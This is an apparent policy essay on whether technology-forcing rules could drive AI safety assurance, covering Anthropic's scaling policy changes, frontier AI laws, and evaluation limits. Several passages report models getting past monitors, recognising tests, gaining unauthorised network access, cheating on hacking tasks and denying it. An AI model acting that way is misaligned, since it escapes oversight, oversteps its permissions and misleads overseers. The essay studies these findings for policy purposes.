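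Such a demanding target was supposed to create urgency, but Karnofsky reports that the urgency behind ASL-3 disappeared. Teams could try long shots that would probably waste their time, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

The higher levels also put pressure on Anthropic when it assesses its own models. If it declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have to slow down alone, which would hurt it badly and, in Karnofsky's view, do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. Carmakers had similar reasons to slant their reports in the 1970s, but the EPA could subpoena their data and test their cars.

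Anthropic's public statements show how much depended on judgement. On 10 February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, defined as the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them. This was the closest the policy came to requiring safety assurance. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the policy did not require one. Two weeks later, the company removed the threshold and the commitment to write an affirmative case.

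### Ambitious but achievable targets

Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. The target should also be clearly worth reaching, because a public goal draws effort away from other work. The defences against jailbreaks were ambitious and turned out to be achievable. On one reading by staff, ASL-3 security was achievable but not very ambitious, and on another it was ambitious but not achievable. The higher levels were nowhere near achievable. He blames the way he and others had set the targets, which was to ask what would make the risk low without asking what engineers could do in time.

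Congress set the exhaust limits in much the same way, mainly from what healthy air required. But students had already built a car that met the limits, which is consistent with Karnofsky's rule. The rule is harder to use in advance. In 2023 Karnofsky assumed that companies would object to targets they could not reach, and that some targets that looked impossible might be achievable. A regulator who relied on companies to say which targets were impossible would have set much weaker exhaust limits in 1970.

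The higher levels may also have failed because nobody could enforce them. The policy was voluntary, it applied to one company in a close race, and that company could rewrite it. In the earlier model of a company's decision, p is the chance that the rule will be relaxed, and research is worth less as p rises. A company that writes its own rule also controls p. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of such a policy, which implies that p is close to 1.

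Suppose p is 0.95, and keep the earlier invented figures of an even chance of success and a $2 billion loss. The research is then worth 0.5 × 0.05 × $2 billion, or $50 million, far less than its $300 million cost. A company would therefore have little reason to hurry, even towards a target it had a good chance of reaching.

ASL-3 is some evidence for Karnofsky's explanation, because it was as voluntary as the higher levels and still produced results. But Anthropic could meet ASL-3 and keep competing, whereas ASL-4 might have kept it from competing for years, so staff had much better reason to expect the company to abandon ASL-4. Since the hardest target was also the least believable, one company's experience is not enough to tell whether difficulty or lack of credibility mattered more.

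A law could fix part of this by binding every developer within its reach. A company would then lose less ground to competitors by complying, and no company could repeal the law alone. The failure of ASL-4 is therefore weak evidence against binding rules. But Anthropic's engineers had no promising plan for keeping out state-backed attackers, and a law would not have given them one.

Karnofsky expects governments to find it much easier to require practices that AI companies already follow than ones nobody follows. If so, voluntary policies would lead to technology-following rules. Companies might then have the same reason as California's carmakers in the early 1960s to keep quiet about what they can do.

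### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general commitment to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Required |
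| Security against state-backed attackers | Expected at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Argument that models able to automate AI research are safe | Required from AI R&D-4 | Recommended for the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
| Plans for future safeguards | Set by the next safety levels | Public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Adds an overall risk assessment every three to six months |

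Anthropic's main reason is that the risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic cannot match their safeguards. Neither promise applies in a close race where some competitors are careless, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for dropping the old commitment.

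Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open. They later viewed it more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and then used its escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to the risk, even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer a company to admit its limits. But they note that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, and that its argument about competitors implies that it should campaign harder for regulation.

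Other people had understood the pause as a promise and felt misled. Anthropic had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and in October 2024 it wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment". The escape clause was in a footnote. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct the impression, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for it. The new roadmap relies on Anthropic being embarrassed to miss a public goal. The loss of trust could weaken it, because people who no longer take Anthropic's goals seriously are less likely to criticize the company for missing one.

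### From April to December 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company could pause whenever it saw fit, but did not promise that it would. Version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to approve outside reviewers. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December.

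The roadmap has provided an early test of Karnofsky's rule. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027 and a technical path in mind. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met the goal on 6 October. This is encouraging, although Anthropic chose the goal, judged the result, and could measure success by comparing its findings with the outsiders'. The two goals it had completed by April, launching some security research projects and writing an internal report, were easier.

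Karnofsky also expected companies to assess their models more honestly once a bad result no longer meant a pause. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based this on the future models it expected, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Under the old policy, a model that crossed the main threshold would have needed security that Anthropic did not know how to build. The announcement fits Karnofsky's prediction, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

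Later that month Anthropic did slow down alone. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company might extend the delay in January and was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

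Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the delay as the company's own choice and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is evidence against Karnofsky's view that no company would slow down alone, though six weeks is far less than the years he thought ASL-4 might take. Investors did not seem to mind, and the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement.

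*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that a company with high standards pushes its competitors to match them, but also wants legislation that would bind all companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports legislation too, but calls the standard Anthropic is setting for its competitors "woefully inadequate".

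## 2023 to 2026: what AI law demands and what developers can show

The legislation Amodei wants would add to several existing laws on frontier models. As of December 2026, none of these laws requires safety evidence that developers do not know how to produce. Most require a company to publish its own safety plan and follow it. A few proposals would go further.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main demand | Who decides whether a model is safe enough |
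|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, using state-of-the-art tests | The developer, supervised by the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The developer |
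| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | The developer, with an auditor's review |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Unsettled until minimum standards appear |
| California's SB 1047, mid-2024 drafts | Governor vetoed a later version | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | The developer, then the courts |
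| Amodei's plan | Proposal | Risk assessments, outside tests and a waiting period | The government, which could block training |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in Congress | No superintelligent systems or listed precursors | Congress, in advance |

### Laws that require disclosure

SB 53 applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish a framework describing how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce catastrophic risks, protect model weights and use outside assessors. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law sets no standard for these practices. A company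 could truthfully publish that it does not know whether its model is dangerous and still release the model, if its own framework allowed that.

The law makes the framework binding. A company that breaks its own rules, or makes a materially false statement about following them, can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group, and a smaller share for the others. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

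Making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He says the framework contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

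Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 before passing it. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and made companies' assessments of internally used models confidential. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger bill.

New York's law went through a similar change. The legislature's June 2025 version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban. The governor's amendments brought the law closer to California's (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*), though it still goes further in some ways. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) notes that New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and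 that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. California's technology department can only recommend changes to the definitions of who the law covers.

Illinois's law includes the audits that California had dropped. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but they can't provide tests that haven't been developed yet.

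The White House accord has a similar gap. Six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters. The auditors will have no common standard to apply until 31 January 2027, when the minimum standards for internal controls are due.

### Europe's "state of the art" and its missing standards

The EU AI Act comes closer to demanding a result. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable after allowing a margin for error.

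However, the company chooses its own criteria for what is acceptable and must justify them to the Commission. The duty to use state-of-the-art methods becomes stricter only when somebody improves those methods, which makes it a technology-following rule. It can bring careless companies up to the standard of careful ones, but it sets no deadline for the leading companies to improve.

Another part of the Act shows what can happen when a legal duty arrives before the technical standards. Companies that supply "high-risk" AI, such as software for screening job applicants, must meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The EU asked its standards bodies to turn these into detailed specifications by April 2025, and they missed the date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties, mainly because the standards were not ready. The European Parliament and the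 member states agreed on new dates in May 2026:

| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The unfinished standards were not the only cause, since companies had also lobbied for relief and some governments had been slow to appoint regulators. Even so, the outcome resembles *Chrysler*, in which the court made NHTSA postpone passive restraints until it had specified a proper dummy. NHTSA fixed the specification in eight months, while the European standards, which cover fairly ordinary qualities of software, were still unfinished more than two years after the Commission first asked for them.

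### What stricter proposals would accept as proof

SB 1047 was the closest an American state came to requiring safety assurance for frontier models. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as a stricter forerunner of SB 53. Mid-2024 drafts required developers to write a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The protocol and the tests it described would have served as the proof. The bill did not specify how much evidence made an assurance reasonable, so courts would eventually have had to decide.

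In August 2024 lawmakers replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. The change mattered because assurance is about the outcome, so a court could have found that nobody's evidence was good enough. Under a duty of reasonable care, courts judge a company's conduct by what a sensible company could have done at the time, which can be more than the industry's usual practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, which few tugs had but which were already on sale. A duty of reasonable care therefore cannot easily force a company to invent something.

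Amodei's plan of November 2026 relies on risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block training it considered too risky, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Officials would judge the best evidence available, without waiting for proof.

The strength of that power would depend on who had the burden of proof. Under the 1970 Clean Air Act, a carmaker that wanted a suspension had to show that the technology was unavailable. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in autumn 2026, would have set what Calvin called an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a model. The assurance gap helps the developer if officials must prove that a model is dangerous, but it keeps the model off the market if the developer must prove that it is safe.

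The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would avoid that question. According to the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced AI development. A safety case would not make a banned system legal, but officials would still need to measure whether a system had the banned abilities, which evaluators already find difficult.

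### A low rating that depends on limited abilities

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate an upper limit on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release, running the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the limit. From other evidence, METR judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

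This matters because Anthropic's case for safety depends heavily on what its models cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, builds its argument about misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, from eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. The company supports this second claim with four kinds of evidence:

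- its experience with earlier models;
- experiments in which it deliberately designed training to produce bad behaviour;
- an analysis of how it trained these particular models;
- tests of the finished models.

Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail. Abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide. Models might also recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would weaken the fourth kind of evidence.

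Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check the company's systems or data. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing.

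Such a rating can be correct but soon go out of date. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but each new model weakens that argument. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a security commentator's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The summary adds that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart.

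An outside review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the report's February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Confidentiality makes such ratings harder for the public to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were also quite unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Carmakers in 1972 could at least see the EPA's calculations and challenge them in court.

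### Models that are harder to watch

A developer that cannot prove a model has good aims can try to catch the model doing something harmful. A second AI model, called a monitor, reads the first model's actions and sometimes its written reasoning, and can block an action. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, examined how well monitoring works using the institute's tests of frontier models before release. It found that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than expected.

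Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and when testers ask them to, they can better control what their reasoning reveals. In another test, the researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed computing environments). Recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The models were following instructions, so the test measured how well they could avoid detection, not how often they would try to unprompted. But the institute has seen unsanctioned behaviour in its own testing, and Taylor and colleagues write that developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended.

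The problem may grow as models improve. A November 2026 OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues found that models' ability to reason without writing down their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. If this holds, making models more capable will also tend to make their reasoning harder to read, unless developers find a way to separate the two.

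### Test recognition

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and its tests of the model show why a good result can be hard to interpret. The model scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, but the system card, OpenAI's published account of its tests, reported more signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated. An unchanged score is weaker evidence of alignment when the model recognises more of the tests.

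A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of the tasks it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share s of the tests:

measured misbehaviour = (1 − s) × m

If m is 2 per cent and the model recognises half the tests, the testers see misbehaviour in 1 per cent of them. If a newer model recognises 80 per cent, they see 0.4 per cent. The result looks 60 per cent better, although the model behaves just as badly in real use. Testers could correct for this if they knew s, but a model may recognise a test without giving any sign of it. OpenAI's findings therefore establish that recognition is a growing problem, but do not show how the model would have behaved if it had not recognised the tests.

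METR (2026) made the same point about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on that model was that the model's awareness of evaluations might have weakened the company's alignment tests.

Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models a real connection. Developers therefore need more than a model that behaves well in tests, since it may act recklessly in the real world if it believes it is in a test.

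The investigation also shows that a search for bad behaviour can miss some of it. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering records for METR in August, it found transcripts the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and found no other cases as serious. The wider search makes it less likely that another incident of that kind went unnoticed, but it could detect only the signs of internet access that Anthropic looked for.

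### Where the evidence has improved

Developers can show clearer progress on preventing misuse, because outsiders can attack a safeguard and measure how long it lasts. In December 2025 the UK government reported that its testers needed several hours to find a general-purpose jailbreak, roughly 40 times as long as the minutes they had needed for an earlier generation of models. The testers still found a way past every system they tested.

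A tested safeguard may not always be switched on. According to the summary of Anthropic's August report, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its automatic filters and raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Better monitoring could have caught this ordinary operational failure, and a law could require such monitoring today without forcing any new science.

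### People and money for safety research

The case for a technology-forcing rule depends on developers being able to do more research if they had to. The field is small. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety. The Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AISI, had raised £27 million with its partners by February 2026 and announced its first 60 projects. Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, more than ten thousand times as much. The first sum is for a grant programme and the second is for one company's long-term purchases for all its work, so the ratio is little guide to what safety research needs, but it does suggest that money is not the main limit.

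Staff may be scarcer, but companies can move them. In November 2026, Anthropic began transferring 100 or more employees to safety and security, a number equal to about a sixth of McAleese's worldwide count. Not all of them will research assurance, and engineers who are good at building models may need time to become useful at it. Still, the transfer and the small share of computing power that Anthropic gave to safety in July are good evidence that at least one developer had capacity it was using for something else.

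AI models could add to that capacity. According to Calvin, Claude already leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI development tasks, and some of that labour could go into safety research. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. People would still have to check such work, because a model with a hidden objective might leave out the most important flaw.

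## Whether the conditions for technology forcing hold for AI safety assurance

The large carmakers always had money and engineers, yet the exhaust limits, the passive restraint rule and California's electric-car quota had very different results. This suggests that a technology-forcing rule needs several conditions besides capable companies, and AI safety assurance meets some of them much better than others.

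### The measurement objection

The passive restraint rule stalled in *Chrysler* because two properly made crash-test dummies could give different readings. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, expect similar trouble with AI. They consider a rule technically feasible if engineers agree on a way to carry it out. A rule can fail this test because it needs technology that does not exist, or because a word such as "fairness" has conflicting technical meanings. They find no technical consensus on the standards AI regulators should apply.

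In 1972 an engineer could fit a new catalyst, run the car through the driving cycle and measure whether emissions had fallen. A researcher who tries to train a hidden objective out of a model has no comparable test, because a drop in visible misbehaviour may only mean that the model has become better at hiding it. A rule demanding assurance would therefore have to force the development of a reliable test as well as models that pass it.

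A weak test also weakens the penalty. Suppose a safe model passes the regulator's test with probability a, and an unsafe one with probability b. In the earlier investment model, research that might make a model safe is then worth

q(1 − p)(a − b)L

where q is the chance that the research succeeds, p the chance that the government relaxes the rule, and L the loss from failing the test. For an exhaust test, a is close to 1 and b close to 0. With an even chance of success, certain enforcement and a $2 billion loss, the research is worth $1 billion. If an AI test passes 90 per cent of safe models and 80 per cent of unsafe ones, the same research is worth only $100 million, less than its $300 million cost. A larger fine would restore the incentive, but a tenth of the companies with safe models would have to pay it.

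Companies might also raise their scores without making anything safer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a systematic study of harmlessness tests, which found that many of them mostly measured a model's general ability. A company could score better on such a test by building a more capable model, which might be more dangerous.

### Replies to the objection

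Supporters can reply that a rule can force better tests too, as the dissenting judge argued in *Chrysler*. A regulator could have one team train some models with a hidden objective and some without, then score auditors on how well they tell the two apart. This would measure a and b directly, and the rule could set a target for the difference between them. The main weakness is that an objective that arises by accident may be harder to find than one researchers planted.

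Whether developers would want a better test depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator accepts weak evidence, a stricter test can only hurt a company whose model might fail it. But when the regulator rejects such evidence, a company that believes its model is safe gains from a test good enough to show that.

The car cases only partly support this reply, because the engineers who improved the crash-test dummy and the exhaust tests already understood what they were trying to measure.

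Casper and colleagues would start with rules that generate evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that limited science can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 goals include registering frontier models, having outsiders assess the risks, documenting shutdown procedures and protecting whistleblowers. Without such duties, companies have a reason to avoid writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents against them in court. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require some of this. However, a company could file every report without inventing a better test, so these rules would prepare for technology forcing but would not themselves force new technology.

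Another reply is that regulators can already measure some narrow harms. Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* argues that existing evaluations are "much better than nothing" and that it should be illegal to release a billion-dollar model without any evaluations. That would be a technology-following rule, but a regulator could also use such evaluations to set a target that no developer has yet reached. The objection then applies only to harms that nobody can measure, though these include the ones that worry Russell most.

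AI may also speed up the research, so a deadline that human researchers could not meet alone might become realistic. But people would still need to check the AI's work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI reported that in one evaluation, which a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's test systems. AI will probably help most where people can easily check the answer, as with a computer-checked proof, and least where they have to judge whether a long experiment was done honestly.

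### Recognised tests and defeat devices

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test resembles the Volkswagen diesels that cut their emissions only during laboratory tests. The closest example is in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post about a model that Anthropic released that autumn. In a task designed to tempt it into cheating, Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The comparison used a single task, and the post describes its findings as "very tentative".

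Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a different pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for moved the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was true or false. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between evaluation and real use.

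The comparison with a defeat device fails here, because a carmaker installs one to make the car look better in the test. A regulator who assumed that AI models always behave better in tests would have misjudged all six of these. The models seem to have acted on predictions of what the testers wanted, and a wrong prediction can make a safe model look unsafe.

Hsu and Arnesen's method suggests an AI version of road testing. A regulator could make developers measure the same kind of decision in tests and in real use, and report the difference. This would work for common decisions, such as whether an agent obeys a warning, but the regulator would learn little about a catastrophic act that no model has yet had the chance to attempt.

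### A known technical path

A working prototype supported the exhaust limits, and the EPA won its 1981 case on diesel soot because it could list the steps still needed to develop the technology. AI developers could probably write such a list for filters that block dangerous requests, which have already improved a great deal, but not yet for proving that a model has no hidden objective. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that models that are safe by design or come with formal guarantees will need "genuine scientific breakthroughs" rather than gradual improvement.

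Supporters can answer that a deadline is especially useful when it is unclear which approach will work, because it gives companies a reason to try several. But in the investment model, even a firm deadline has no effect once the chance of success is too low, so the hardest problems would need public research funding first.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose a way to start regulating before anyone knows the path. Developers would first have to follow broad principles, such as making their systems safe and secure, while regulators and outside experts closely watched how they did so. The government would urgently build up its own expertise, and more specific rules would follow as good practice became clearer. The proposal rests on seven assumptions:

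- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are the people best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertain requirements.

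Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better from the start if these assumptions are wrong. The third assumption is doubtful, because the catalytic converter's core technology came mainly from suppliers. The sixth may also be optimistic, since METR's reviewers struggled to interpret Anthropic's evidence even with extensive private data. Principles also set no deadline, so any forcing would have to come from supervisors who kept asking for more.

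### Suppliers and rivals outside the resisting companies

Engelhard wanted to sell catalysts and Honda wanted to sell cars, so both had reasons to contradict the companies that called the exhaust limits impossible. Universities, testing organisations and developers that advertise their safety work might play a similar role in AI. A developer with convincing evidence of safety could weaken its rivals' case for delay, as Honda did.

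But Engelhard had a physical product to sell, whereas competitors can copy a safety technique once its inventor publishes it, and most of the cost comes before anyone knows whether it works. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that companies therefore probably do too little exploratory safety research. It suggests making AI companies buy insurance from a jointly owned insurer, which would in effect pool their money for research. It acknowledges that insurers would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on the products they insured. Arbel proposes patents that inventors must license to everyone on fair terms at a modest royalty, so that a technique could spread and still earn its inventor money.

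Outside researchers also need models to experiment on. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring large developers to release small "analog" models, trained much like their largest models and distilled from them. Researchers could then develop and check safety methods without access to the full models. The proposal depends on those methods also working on the larger models, which is doubtful when they target abilities that appear mainly in the most capable models, such as recognising when they are being tested.

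### Which companies the rule binds

The cellulosic ethanol mandate penalized refiners, although other companies had to invent the technology. Regulators could make a similar mistake with AI by regulating only the businesses that adapt a model for customers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* how this could make products less safe.

In the simplest version of their model, a general developer brings an AI system to safety level x, and a specialist, such as a medical software company, raises it to y. Revenue rises with the final level of safety, and the two companies share it. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. With invented figures for revenue and cost and an equal split, the gains are:

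developer's gain = y − x²

specialist's gain = y − (y − x)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.5 and the final safety level is 1.0. If the law requires the specialist alone to reach 0.8, the developer can choose to add nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement. The developer gains slightly, the specialist loses heavily, and the product becomes less safe.

| Rule | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's gain | Specialist's gain |
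|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The last row shows how stricter rules can help everyone. Each company would add more safety if it could be sure the other would too, and the law provides that assurance. Both effects can still occur in the full model, where the companies negotiate their shares after learning the rule.

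The model assumes that safety is a single number that the regulator can measure and enforce, and that customers pay more for it. Neither assumption fits AI safety assurance well. The warning is still useful for legislators who want to regulate only the uses of AI, because weak duties on users may let frontier developers do less about safety.

### Penalties, rewards and the best-prepared company

Congress repeatedly postponed the exhaust limits because enforcing them could have stopped the sale of most new cars. The threat to block a new AI model is more credible because customers can keep using the previous one. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* argues that the power to block a release is the missing forcing function, because voluntary policies are failing under competitive pressure. It proposes combining this power with outside standards and independent audits. A government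 might still hesitate if blocking a release made a large national company fall behind foreign rivals.

The company that prepares best also needs protection, as the D.C. Circuit recognised in 1973 when it worried about Ford. The government can slow careless companies or help careful ones, and *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two in a model of a race.

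In the model, companies compete for a large prize. An unsafe company moves s times as fast as a safe one, but if it wins, it loses everything with probability r. When the prize is large enough:

- safe development is better for the group if r > 1 − 1/s;
- companies tend to choose it without incentives only if r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 comes from how the companies share the prize. A safe company gets half the prize against another safe company and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe company can get the whole prize against a safe rival and half against another unsafe one. If unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these thresholds, companies tend to take risks that leave the group worse off.

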